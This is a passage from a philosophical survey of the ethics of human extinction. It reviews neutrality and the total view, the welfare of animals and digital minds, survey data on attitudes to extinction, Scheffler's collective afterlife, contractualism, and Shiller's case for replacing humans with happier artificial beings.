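At least one of the assumptions behind the contradiction must be rejected, but this argument doesn't settle which. Broome can attribute the contradiction to neutrality, since it doesn't arise on the total view, where A and E are worth 5 and D is worth 10. But the argument does show that a defender of neutrality has a good reason to drop the decomposition principle, beyond wanting to save neutrality.

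Both views have uncomfortable implications. Neutrality implies that a policy which makes everyone now alive slightly worse off may be no worse overall if it also creates enough moderately happy people. The total view implies that when a couple could have had a happy child but didn't, the world is worse than it could have been, at least if nobody else is affected. It also seems to imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion superb lives worth 100 each add up to one trillion, while two trillion lives barely worth living, at 1 each, add up to two trillion, so the second world is better on this view.

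### Can neutrality support survival?

Some critics think that neutrality favours extinction. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that it is hard to interpret the intuition without creating reasons in social policy to favour an empty future. Any long future will include some miserable people, whose misery counts against it, and if the happy people count for nothing, their happiness can't offset that misery.

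Mogensen replies that this reasoning depends on the decomposition principle, which defenders of neutrality already have good reason to reject. Suppose Ann has welfare 5, and we add Ben at −1 and Carl at 5. This is better than adding both at 1, because Carl gains 4 and Ben loses only 2. By neutrality, adding both at 1 is not worse than adding no one, so adding Ben at −1 and Carl at 5 isn't worse either, which means that happy lives can offset miserable ones without making the world better.

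The same greed creates a difficulty for Frick's appeal to final value because, as Mogensen points out, neutral additions can cancel out good things as well as bad ones. Suppose Ann's wellbeing rises from 5 to 6 and Ben is added at 1. This should be an improvement, since one change is good and the other is neutral. But it would be better still if both had 5, and neutrality implies that this outcome is no better than Ann existing alone at 5. So the original change can't be an improvement. If humanity survives, billions of new people will come into existence, and the neutral addition of their lives might cancel out humanity's final value in the same way.

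Mogensen says only that this could happen, and the numbers don't show how large a good the new lives could offset. Still, Frick can't simply add humanity's value to a sum in which new people count as zero. In 2022 he proposed a different solution, in which whether one outcome is better than another can depend on what other outcomes were available. For instance, choosing B when C was also possible might be unjust to Ben, and that injustice would make B worse. Mogensen objects that the outcomes could come about by natural causes rather than by anyone's choice. Nobody would then have treated Ben unjustly, and the original puzzle would return.

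### Science, art and glory

Extinction would prevent future achievements as well as future happiness. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that someone who cares most about achievements in science, art and moral progress should also want humanity to last, because the highest achievements would come in later centuries. Ord's description of our potential as "vast and glorious" has some of the same appeal. Mogensen compares it to the choice facing Achilles, who could go home to a long, contented life or win glory and die young at Troy.

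Perfectionism is the view that excellence is valuable in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happy. Thomas Hurka, the philosopher who has developed it in most detail, thinks achievements don't add up the way happiness does. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, who directed the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* in the 1970s. His later films include real achievements by ordinary standards, but his career might have been greater if he had retired in 1980. If the average level of achievement matters for humanity too, a long future of comfortable mediocrity could make human history worse, and an early end might be better, just as Achilles thought a short, glorious life was better for him than a long, ordinary one.

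Hurka also discusses the idea that only the first instance of an achievement has its full value. The first ascent of a mountain is worth the most and later ascents are worth less, until repeating the climb adds nothing. If the number of things worth doing is limited, a civilisation that lasts long enough will run out of them.

This makes achievement a weaker reason than happiness for wanting humanity to last as long as possible. But averaging suits an artist's career better than it suits science. A modest discovery in 2300 would add to what people understand even if it lowered the average brilliance of discoveries since Newton, and it would be odd to wish nobody had made it.

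Which successors could adequately replace humanity also depends on the kind of perfectionism. According to what Hurka calls narrow perfectionism, the good life for humans consists in developing the capacities central to human nature. Mogensen finds this hard to apply over very long periods, because human nature may change. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, humans have evolved into the childlike Eloi. Their lack of science isn't a failure to live up to their nature, because their nature no longer includes it. Someone who still thinks the loss of science is terrible must value science itself, and then it is unclear why the scientists would have to be human.

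### Is the future worth having?

The second step of the Argument from Additional Lives assumes that most future lives would be good. Surveys give this some support for humans. Mogensen cites international figures in which about 84% of people describe themselves as very happy or quite happy, though he notes that some philosophers think people exaggerate. The well-being of non-humans, which also counts toward the total, is more uncertain.

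Farm animals alone might make humanity's survival bad on balance. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people believe that such birds have lives not worth living. The philosopher Todd May has suggested taking seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and will probably continue to. Others think the birds' lives are dull and short but not terrible. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk point out that the birds have ample food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter.

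Wild animals complicate the sum further, because human influence has sharply reduced their numbers. If their lives are good on the whole, this decline has reduced the world's happiness, a loss rarely mentioned in discussions of extinction. If their lives are bad, because most of them starve or are eaten soon after birth, it has reduced the world's suffering. Someone who holds the total view can't say whether human survival is good without some opinion on how good or bad wild animals' lives are.

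One version of the total view makes human lives harder to outweigh. It gives each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as understanding and one for ordinary pleasure and pain, and any difference in the first takes priority over the second. Suppose a human life is worth (100, 20) and a chicken's life is slightly bad, at (0, −1). One human and a million chickens add up to (100, −999,980), which is better than a world with nobody in it because 100 is greater than 0. Adding more chickens would never change that. Mogensen offers this view as a way to resist the case for extinction, and it also avoids the repugnant conclusion. But it implies that one person's understanding could outweigh any amount of mild animal misery, which will strike many people as too convenient for humans.

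Digital minds could matter more than chickens and herrings combined, because they might be easy to copy and so could exist in very large numbers. If humans treated them as tools, much as they now treat farm animals, human survival could lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Even a future without suffering could be controversial. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy that runs on copies of human minds, many of which are "spurs" that exist for a few minutes or hours to do one task and then end.

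Suppose each spur has a mildly pleasant existence worth 0.1. On the total view, a trillion spurs are a gain of 100 billion. On *critical-level* views, a new life improves the world only if it is worth more than some positive amount. If that amount is 10, each spur counts as a loss of 9.9, and a trillion spurs are a loss of 9.9 trillion. People who agree about how every spur feels can therefore still disagree about whether the future is very good or very bad.

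Mogensen doesn't try to settle whether the future will be good on balance, and nothing he reports would justify much confidence either way. This uncertainty doesn't refute the Argument from Additional Lives, but the argument's conclusion now depends on how later people treat animals and digital minds. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has as much reason to improve that treatment as to prolong humanity.

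### An argument that doesn't mention humans

On the total view, only the sum of well-being matters, so it makes no difference whether humans or machines have it. Ten billion conscious machines with 50 units of well-being each would be exactly as good as ten billion humans with the same well-being, and ten billion machines with 51 units each would be better, apart from any harm done in replacing the humans.

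That harm would be terrible by ordinary standards, but it looks small beside the same numbers that make extinction look so bad. Take the cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, and suppose successors would live in the same numbers but 1% better. The improvement would be worth as much as 10¹⁴ human lives, more than ten thousand times the present population. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong to kill everyone for this improvement needs a moral rule that doesn't depend on adding up the value of lives, such as a right not to be killed. A believer in the total view can accept such a rule, because the view ranks outcomes and doesn't by itself determine what people may do. But a right not to be killed would only protect the people who have it. It wouldn't give them a reason to want further generations of humans if they could peacefully make way for happier successors, as Derek Shiller thinks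 they should.

Some people who care about the long-term future openly accept this consequence. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on whether to prioritise survival or a better future. A note in its *Discussion Thread* defines "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the expected value probably lies in futures where digital minds flourish.

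We can still have a practical reason to prefer humans. We know that humans are conscious and can be happy, and nobody knows this about machines, although Matthew Barnett argues that even a civilisation of unaligned AIs might contain a good deal of value. Mogensen describes another reason, which is that people who start from present human values and revise them for good reasons may be more likely to reach a morally good future than whatever species or machine might take over from us. On this reasoning, it wouldn't matter if our descendants became very unlike us, as long as they changed for the right reasons. But both reasons treat humans as the safer means to a good future, and better evidence about machines could remove them.

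Neutrality implies that happy successors wouldn't make the world better by existing, which removes the main reason for creating them. But it still allows humans to lose out to them, because Broome's example works just as well if Ben is a happy machine. Ann loses something so that Ben can exist, and the result is not worse than if she had kept what she had. To object on Ann's behalf, a defender of neutrality would have to appeal to what people owe her, or to some value other than Ann's and Ben's well-being.

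### What people say about extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested how many people share Parfit's judgement that the end of humanity would be far worse than a disaster that almost ended it. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make humanity's recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

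Other participants considered four variations of the scenario. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras. In another, they sterilized people without killing anyone. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The fourth described that future as very long and "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression.

The researchers gave the full set of scenarios to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They gave only the original scenario and the very good future to 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share of people in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who gave the expected ranking.

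| Scenario | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that when people first imagine extinction, they think mostly about the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless someone points them out. The increase when participants read the reminder supports this. So does the increase under sterilisation in Britain, although the corresponding difference in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

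The low figures for the original scenario don't mean that most people see no further loss in Being Extinct. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts every death equally will choose the second difference only if they think losing humanity's future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. A person could hold a very strong further-loss view, that this loss is as bad as four billion deaths, and still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad.

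Sterilisation is the scenario closest to Glover's story, and the results suggest that people are about as divided over that story as philosophers are. The zebra result is harder to explain by the number of happy lives, since few participants can have been thinking about the zebras that might have lived over the next million years. It seems more likely that they didn't want the species to disappear, which is closer to Frick's view than to the total view.

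The very good future had the largest effect, so the quality of future lives matters to people. But participants given that version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, which was not in the original version. Some may have been responding to the lost happiness and others to the lost culture, and the experiment can't separate the two reactions.

Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether people accept the first step of the Argument from Additional Lives. In an earlier part of the same research, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, which found that people considered it good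 to create new happy people. That counts against the claim that neutrality is common sense, though the answers to Schubert and colleagues' question suggest that many people don't feel strongly about it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each, between 66% and 70% of participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad, between 6% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The researchers gave the first American sample a list of possible reasons, and the ones people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

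These reasons would apply differently if humans had successors. Machines that continued human science and art might preserve much of the progress, and a gentle enough transition might cause no pain. People who think the duty to future generations requires those generations to be human would still see the transition as failing them, while others might not. None of these experiments included the variation on Glover's case in which the last generation leaves conscious machines behind, so they don't show how many people would accept AI successors.

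## Survival valued for the sake of people now alive

Other philosophers ask what humanity's survival gives to people alive today, who get no special weight in Frick's argument or the total view. Samuel Scheffler thinks it gives them a great deal, because much of what people do makes sense only if others come after them. James Lenman and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also appeal to the concerns of actual people, but they see little to regret in human extinction if it respects those concerns.

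### Asteroids and infertility

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Despite the title, he doesn't believe that anyone survives death. By the "collective afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death.

He expects that most people would feel deep dismay about the asteroid. He thinks few would shrug it off because they won't be there to see it, and few would weigh the end of love and joy against the end of torture and genocide. If so, people care about things they will never experience, and they care about more than whether the consequences are good on balance.

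Some of the dismay would be about loved ones dying violently and too soon. To exclude this, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live to old age, as in Glover's story, but no drug keeps them cheerful. In James's Britain, suicides have increased, and people have lost so much interest in sex that the government runs national porn shops. People lavish attention on dolls and pets because there are no babies. The main character still tries to enjoy books, wine and nature, but rarely can.

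Scheffler's argument doesn't depend on all these details being right. His *afterlife conjecture* is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them.

### Which activities need a future

Cancer research is vulnerable in two ways. A cure may be so far off that scientists run out of time to find it. Even if they found one tomorrow, most of its value would have come from saving people in later centuries, who would never exist. Much political activism and institutional reform has the same weakness. In James's world, a reform that took forty years to win would arrive when every voter was at least sixty-five.

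Scheffler describes traditions as practices meant to preserve what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation. The last generation could still celebrate its festivals but could not hand them on. Traditions and communities also make the future feel less alien. People who belong to them can think of the world after their death as a party they had to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers.

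He is less sure about art and scholarship, which often have an imagined audience. He is also unsure about food, music and the enjoyment of nature, though he suspects that these pleasures matter partly because of their place in a whole life, and that a life matters partly because of its place in a longer history. Other things would clearly still matter. People would still want relief from severe pain, friendship might become an especially important comfort, and playing a game such as Monopoly would be no more pointless than it is now.

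Scheffler points out that people adopt goals they don't expect to see achieved. Scientists willingly work on cures that may come after their own deaths, but they would lose heart if nobody else were going to be alive to benefit. He concludes that in this respect the existence of unborn strangers matters more to people than their own survival. His claim is that people depend on future generations more than they realise, not that they are altruistic. They may still do far more for themselves than for those generations.

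Scheffler rejects the cynical explanation that the last generation would be upset only because nobody would be left to nurse them. Even if well-programmed robots could look after them, he does not believe they would face the end of humanity as calmly as people now face their own deaths. He also doubts that the distress would come only from shock, since people who had always known they were the last generation might never have gained confidence in their activities.

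Scheffler admits that nobody can run the experiment that would test these predictions, and a novel is weak evidence for them. People might adapt by taking up projects they could finish. Even if the predictions are correct, they show only that people would stop valuing their work, and they might be mistaken to stop.

Scheffler addresses this last point with a drug that would make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would continue. He expects they wouldn't think that taking it would make their activities valuable again. If he is right, they think the value of what they do depends on humanity actually continuing, not just on their believing that it will. Scheffler finds this plausible for cancer research but is less certain about the study of Bulgarian military history. Greaves doubts that lives are less valuable without future generations. She says that wanting to be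 needed by posterity is common but not obviously healthy.

At least some of the value of a generation's work doesn't depend on later generations. A cure found in 2100 would relieve the pain of patients in 2100 whether or not anyone came after them. If each generation's work had value only because the next generation's did, the last generation's work would be worthless, and so would all the work before it, back to the present. The philosopher Mark Johnston has compared such dependence to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors only as long as new ones keep joining.

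### Interest, love and the distant future

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler observes that the scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. If the end were due shortly after Alvy's death, his refusal might make sense. People seem to need humanity to last for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die, but not forever.

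Frick objects that this kind of concern fades over the centuries. For her work to matter, a cancer researcher needs there to be patients for a good while after her death. But it is hard to believe that her work would be worth less if humanity lasted another ten thousand years rather than twenty thousand. So the afterlife conjecture gives her a strong reason to care about extinction in 2100 but little reason to care about it in the year 12,000.

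Scheffler's later work offers a fuller answer. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, distinguishes four reasons for caring:

- *Reasons of interest* come from the afterlife conjecture. Many present activities are more valuable if humanity survives.
- *Reasons of love* come from an attachment to humanity itself. People who love humanity don't want it to die out, just as they don't want a friend to die.
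- *Reasons of valuation* come from attachments to other things that would end with humanity, such as graceful dancing, family celebrations and good jokes.
- *Reasons of reciprocity* come from mutual dependence. Future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for some of the value of what we do.

Frick's objection applies most clearly to reasons of interest. Someone who loves humanity wants it to go on even after their own projects have succeeded. Scheffler traces all four reasons to a disposition to preserve what one already values, much like the one Cohen defends. He thinks this disposition supports a desire for the chain of generations to continue indefinitely. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, similarly argues that the reason to care about humanity's future lies in people's attachment to it, not in their contributions to it.

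This brings Scheffler close to Frick's position, but Scheffler starts from people's attachments rather than from the value of humanity. A person who did not love humanity or care about anything that would end with it might have none of the reasons Scheffler describes for wanting a next generation.

Greaves thinks that if Scheffler's reasons of interest are self-interested, it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight beside the happiness of quadrillions of future people. Scheffler rejects that reading, saying that people have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because those generations already matter to them. Greaves answers that reasons of interest then add nothing to reasons of love. She also thinks that an appeal to love mostly describes people's concern and leaves open why they should love humanity.

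This is a serious problem if the aim is to persuade someone who doesn't care, but less so if it is to explain what people who do care have at stake. A man can have good reason to visit an old friend in hospital without proving that the friend deserves his affection more than the patient in the next bed. Cholbi agrees with Scheffler that people have reason to hope for later generations but argues that this hope doesn't require the outlook on time and value that Scheffler describes.

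### Some generation has to be last

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) uses the examples of rhinoceroses and jazz to argue that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when humanity dies out. But he thinks people have good "generation-centred reasons" to prefer that extinction come later, because they reasonably want successors of their own.

Both claims can be true of Scheffler's infertile world. Suppose belonging to the last generation would be as miserable as James imagines. A cure for infertility would spare everyone now alive, but some later generation would still have to be the last. If that generation were as large and as unhappy, the cure would have postponed the misery without reducing it. Even so, each generation would have a reason to avoid being the last.

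A believer in the total view will reply that all the happy people who lived in between must count for something. Lenman's conclusion therefore needs something like the intuition of neutrality, as well as his view about the value of species. A later ending might also be gentler. A small last generation with centuries to prepare might suffer much less than eight billion people who discovered tomorrow that there would be no more children. The timing would then matter even to someone who cared only about how the last generation fared.

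Lenman thinks other considerations can override the wish for successors. In his view, it doesn't justify bringing large numbers of people into the world when their parents know they will suffer terribly. His position differs from pro-extinctionism because he doesn't think extinction is desirable from either point of view.

### Who could object to extinction?

Finneron-Burns explains when causing extinction would be wrong, which is a narrower question than when extinction would be bad. She uses *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, which holds roughly that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. People can reject a principle only because of how it would affect individuals, so small complaints from a million people don't add up to one enormous complaint, and nobody can object on behalf of the universe.

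In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two as reasons that a contractualist can use. People who never exist have no complaint about not existing. A historian might grieve over the loss of civilisation, but the complaint would then be based on the historian's grief.

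Scheffler shows how serious the psychological harm could be. It might include despair at the end of humanity and the collapse of projects to which people had devoted their lives. Finneron-Burns can recognise all of this without counting the disappearance of the species as a separate wrong. In Torres's terms, she holds an equivalence view about wrongness.

Mogensen raises a problem for the view that extinction would be bad because of the deaths it involves. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The key difference seems to be that others will survive them. A contractualist can reply that a catastrophe makes people die sooner, and that whoever caused it would owe the victims a justification. But two centuries could have equally many premature deaths, equally painful, even if the first ended with humanity flourishing and the second with nobody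 left. The contractualist can object more strongly to the second only if it involves more distress or ruins more projects. People who think the second century would be worse even if nobody saw the end coming will need another theory.

### A slow and voluntary end

Suppose people choose to have fewer children until no one is left. No one dies early or is forced to do anything. If a population of eight billion halved every generation, there would still be about 950 people after twenty-three generations, or nearly seven centuries at thirty years a generation.

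For most of that time, much of what people do would still have a point. Cancer researchers in the first century of the decline would have billions of future patients, and reformers could still build institutions that served their great-grandchildren. Long-lived traditions would be more threatened, since their members usually want them to continue indefinitely. The losses Scheffler predicts would weigh most heavily on the last few generations, which would also be the smallest. If reasons of interest were his only reasons, his objection to a slow decline would be much weaker than his objection to sudden infertility. Reasons of love and valuation give him further grounds to object, because humanity and everything that depends on it would still disappear.

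Scheffler doesn't think consent settles the matter either, since people can freely choose an outcome and still lose something they value, as couples do when they divorce. Nor does he think cheerfulness settles it, because it can rest on false beliefs, as in his example of a drug that induces them. If the last generation felt blissfully certain that its cancer research was as worthwhile as ever, it would be mistaken.

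For Lenman, the impersonal point of view gives no reason to object if humanity ends in seven hundred years instead of seven thousand. His generation-centred reasons would still count against the decline wherever people wanted successors, but it is unclear how much force those reasons would have if a whole generation had stopped wanting successors.

There might be nothing wrong with such an ending on Finneron-Burns's account. If one of the last 950 people had spent her life compiling a dictionary for later readers, she would have a complaint. But a principle that satisfied her would require other people to bear and raise children they didn't want, and their complaint would be much stronger.

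### Machines as the next generation

Conscious machines that outlived humanity could replace later humans in some activities but not others. They would have no use for a cure for cancer, but they might read the dictionary, check the last mathematicians' proofs and play in the orchestras. The people who had worked on these things could then die knowing that somebody would continue their work. John Danaher has similarly argued that artificial offspring could provide a collective afterlife.

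Scheffler briefly considers how people would feel if humanity were about to disappear but a new species of non-human persons were suddenly going to emerge on Earth. They might find "some consolation" in this, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours. He doubts that it would seem as good as human survival, partly because he doubts that people could feel at home in the new species' future. He also denies that shared values are all that matters, since people want humanity to survive even though they know that later humans will change in ways they wouldn't welcome.

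The sudden arrival of the new species makes this case easier for him. Machines that had lived alongside people for generations, learned their songs and nursed them in old age would be much less like strangers. In a blog post, Crocker (2021) questions Scheffler's assumption that people care about successors who are "causally related in familiar ways" to those now alive. He argues that we would and should care for much the same reasons even if the causal connections were very unfamiliar. If Crocker is right, Scheffler's reasons don't automatically exclude heirs that humans build.

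How much the machines console people will depend on why they care about humanity's survival. Those who want their work to be useful may be satisfied if machines can use it. But someone who cares out of attachment to humanity, as Metz recommends, could be glad the machines exist and still mourn the humans.

For a contractualist, machine heirs matter because of how they affect people still alive. They might relieve the last generation's despair, or deepen it if people felt pushed aside. If people decide not to build machines that would have been happy, nobody has grounds to complain about the lost happiness. Once conscious machines exist, though, a contractualist would have good reason to consider their objections to principles too.

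### Ten thousand years from now

Suppose that someone today could bury a device that would kill everyone alive in the year 12,000. These theories clearly imply that this would be wrong, because the victims will be actual people by then, even if none of them is alive now. Burying the device is harder to condemn if it would only make people infertile, and harder still if nobody in the year 12,000 would want children anyway. In that last case, Finneron-Burns would find no one with a complaint, and Lenman would say that, impersonally, humanity had to end at some time and this was as good as any.

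Both can reply that they have left nothing unexplained, because nothing in the final version of the case is bad. This reply is consistent, and people who would like the last humans to have had descendants may be expressing a wish rather than detecting a wrong. But it won't satisfy anyone who thinks humanity has value of its own or that happy lives make the world better.

Scheffler thinks that people do have reason to want humanity to continue indefinitely, so he has to explain why they feel calm about its remote end. He suggests that they don't know how to think about spans such as billions of years. This is plausible for the death of the universe but less convincing for an end ten thousand years away, since archaeologists routinely think about spans of that length. On Westerink's account in *Motivating future-oriented actions* (2020), how much of a future people need depends instead on how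 similar later generations will be to them. A few centuries of people who share many of our concerns might then do more for us than a million years of people who share almost none.

Basing concern on similarity would help to explain why it fades, but would also make it depend on how people change. If humans in the year 12,000 no longer cared about anything we care about, then by Westerink's measure we would have less reason to want them to exist. If they also no longer cared about humanity, Scheffler's reasons would give them little cause to keep it going.

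## The argument for replacing humans with beings who live better

If humanity's survival matters only because living people want it, humanity may end once they stop wanting it. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller goes further. He argues that people should one day choose to let humanity end, so that artificial beings with better lives can take its place. He doesn't number his premises, but they come to this:

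1. Humans will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every way that matters morally.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the flaws that make human lives worse, so these beings could live significantly better lives than humans do.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that sustain humans could sustain artificial beings more efficiently.
4. Humanity could die out gradually at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
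5. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
6. Therefore, once such beings are possible, humans should bring their own species to an end and devote its resources to creating and sustaining them.

Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

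Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. The beings he imagines could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy mathematics. They would also be conscious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* argues that it is doubtful their existence would have much value otherwise. The second premise relies on the point that evolution shaped human bodies for survival and not for happiness. People's joints ache and their minds slow down as they age. They want things they can't have, give in to temptations they later regret, and treat one another cruelly. Shiller sees no reason why designers would have to copy any of this.

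### Harming the future and failing to benefit it

Shiller calls the fifth premise the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it with a less controversial rule, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which says that people shouldn't benefit themselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. His example of a violation is continuing to heat the planet for economic gain.

Both principles have to deal with the non-identity problem. A large change in energy policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so within a few generations different people are born. If a policy makes the world hotter, someone born into that world, with a life still worth living, would never have existed under a policy that kept it cooler. It is hard to say that the policy harmed them, yet most people think it was wrong.

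Suppose a clean policy would lead to a population in 2200 with lives worth 80 each, and a dirty one would lead to an equally large population of different people with lives worth 40. The Nonmaleficence Principle forbids choosing the dirty policy for a small gain. Now suppose lives in 2200 will be worth 40 unless people make a small sacrifice today, which would lead to a population of different people with lives worth 80. Under the Beneficence Principle, they should make the sacrifice. Shiller considers several ways to accept the first conclusion but reject the second.

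One could say that polluters make the future worse, while people who decline to make a sacrifice merely allow it to be worse. Shiller doubts that this difference matters in itself. He thinks it seems to matter because it often goes along with the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions.

One could also say that we mustn't lower anyone's well-being but needn't raise it. But nobody in the example drops from 80 to 40, because the two populations contain different people. So the rule can only mean that we mustn't choose the future at 40 when we could have the one at 80, which means we must choose the one at 80.

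One could also argue that history has a default course, which people must not make worse but have no duty to improve. Shiller replies that there may be no such default when the future depends so heavily on our choices. This reply is less convincing for replacement than for most policies, because there the default is unusually clear: if nobody builds successors, people will presumably go on having human children.

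His other argument is that nearly every large policy will do both harm and good in the far future. A new railway will lead to fatal accidents as well as to jobs and marriages. If we counted the harms against it and ignored the benefits, we could hardly build anything. This argument shows that benefits must be able to offset harms, but it doesn't show that benefits give us a reason to act when there is no harm to offset. Mogensen's example of Ann, Ben and Carl showed that happy lives might offset a miserable one without making the world better.

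### Choosing the best child

Shiller compares his argument with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one "expected to have the best life". Savulescu had medical choices in mind. For example, if a couple using IVF has two healthy-looking embryos and one carries a gene for a painful disease, they should choose the other. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours artificial offspring if they would live better than biological ones, and that being made of silicon is morally irrelevant.

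This principle concerns only the next generation, so he doesn't base his argument on it. If replacement could produce a lasting utopia, every later generation would benefit too, and the reason for replacement would be much stronger.

The comparison has a limit that Shiller doesn't discuss. In the abstract of a later article on PhilArchive, Savulescu and Guy Kahane apply the principle to couples "who decide to have a child", and describe it as a reason to choose among the children those couples could have. Parents who choose between embryos will have a child of their own either way, and the principle doesn't give them a reason to forgo one so that their neighbours can have a happier baby. It therefore supports replacement only if people can regard the machines as their own children too.

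Richard Kraut presumed that people should perpetuate humanity indefinitely because human life could bring great benefits. As Lavazza reports, Timothy Murphy replied that pursuing what is best might instead justify human extinction, if our descendants could enjoy greater goods by moving away from current human nature.

### What Shiller doesn't ask for

The Artificial Replacement Thesis refers to engineering the extinction of the human race, which sounds more violent than what Shiller has in mind. He rules out forcing the change on existing people, and he doesn't want anyone to kill themselves. Humans could have artificial offspring instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last until nobody was left.

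He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", not that anyone must forgo having children. A right to reproductive autonomy may leave that decision to each person, and humanity might do nothing wrong by refusing to replace itself.

These limits make the proposal gentler, but also less likely to lead to extinction. If 99% of eight billion people took his advice, the remaining 80 million would be more than enough to keep the species going, as long as they and their descendants continued to have children. Without force, humanity would end only if practically everyone agreed, and went on agreeing for generations.

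In Truthdig, Torres calls Shiller a pro-extinctionist and warns that successors who wanted humans' resources would have good reason to euthanise humans. Shiller's ban on force addresses this, but it is separate from the comparison of welfare, which would favour the machines just as much if humans refused to be replaced.

### Three objections and Shiller's replies

Shiller first considers the objection that imperfection is good for us. If people were always healthy, rational and successful, their lives might be happy but shallow. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, for example, thinks that achievements are valuable because they are difficult. Shiller accepts that obstacles can improve a life but doubts that humans happen to have the right ones. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that getting out of debt will mean more to them later. If some struggle is good, designers could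 include it by making beings that die, gamble, or look for love and usually fail because of their own insecurities.

This reply works for mountains and hard theorems, which machines could attempt without anyone damaging them first. It works less well for the insecurities. A woman who overcomes a stammer has achieved something, but she would have a grievance against her parents if they had given her the stammer so that she could overcome it. Shiller could answer that overcoming it made her life better, but she might still resent them.

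Another objection is that humans could improve themselves instead. Medicine might cure diseases and delay death, and genetic changes might make people kinder. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher similarly argues that enhancements must work with biological systems that scientists don't fully understand, so experiments could badly hurt the people involved. He adds that a sufficiently enhanced human would in effect be artificial offspring.

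Shiller also says that research is moving faster towards artificial intelligence than towards curing human failings. He is right about progress in intelligence, but his argument depends on progress in making machines happy, and a laboratory can make its machines much more capable without learning anything about what would make them happy.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical happy machines covered the Earth. But he thinks machines could vary far more than humans, who mostly have similar bodies and interests. He also reminds those who value natural diversity that humans have destroyed a great deal of it. A large artificial population could live on some of the Earth's resources and let the rest return to nature.

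He can't put much weight on that last suggestion himself. In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial beings, since wild animals' lives are "desperate and uncertain". That would destroy the wilderness he offers to lovers of nature.

Shiller also questions whether it is fair to create beings with worse lives in order to make the world more varied. Yet he concedes that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities for the sake of diversity. If his worry about fairness is right, this could be unfair to the children born there, whose lives would be worse than those of the machines outside.

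The concession also changes the conclusion, because humanity survives if the communities last, and machines merely receive most of the resources. Whether that would satisfy someone who shares Frick's view depends on whether the communities flourish, and so partly on how large a reserve humans need.

### Better lives and more lives

The intuition of neutrality, which denies that creating happy beings makes the world better, is compatible with part of the argument. Suppose the next generation will contain ten billion individuals whatever happens, either humans with lives worth 50 or machines with lives worth 80. Neutrality implies that neither generation makes the world better than having no next generation. But if it doesn't matter which individuals have the good lives, ten billion lives at 80 are better than ten billion at 50.

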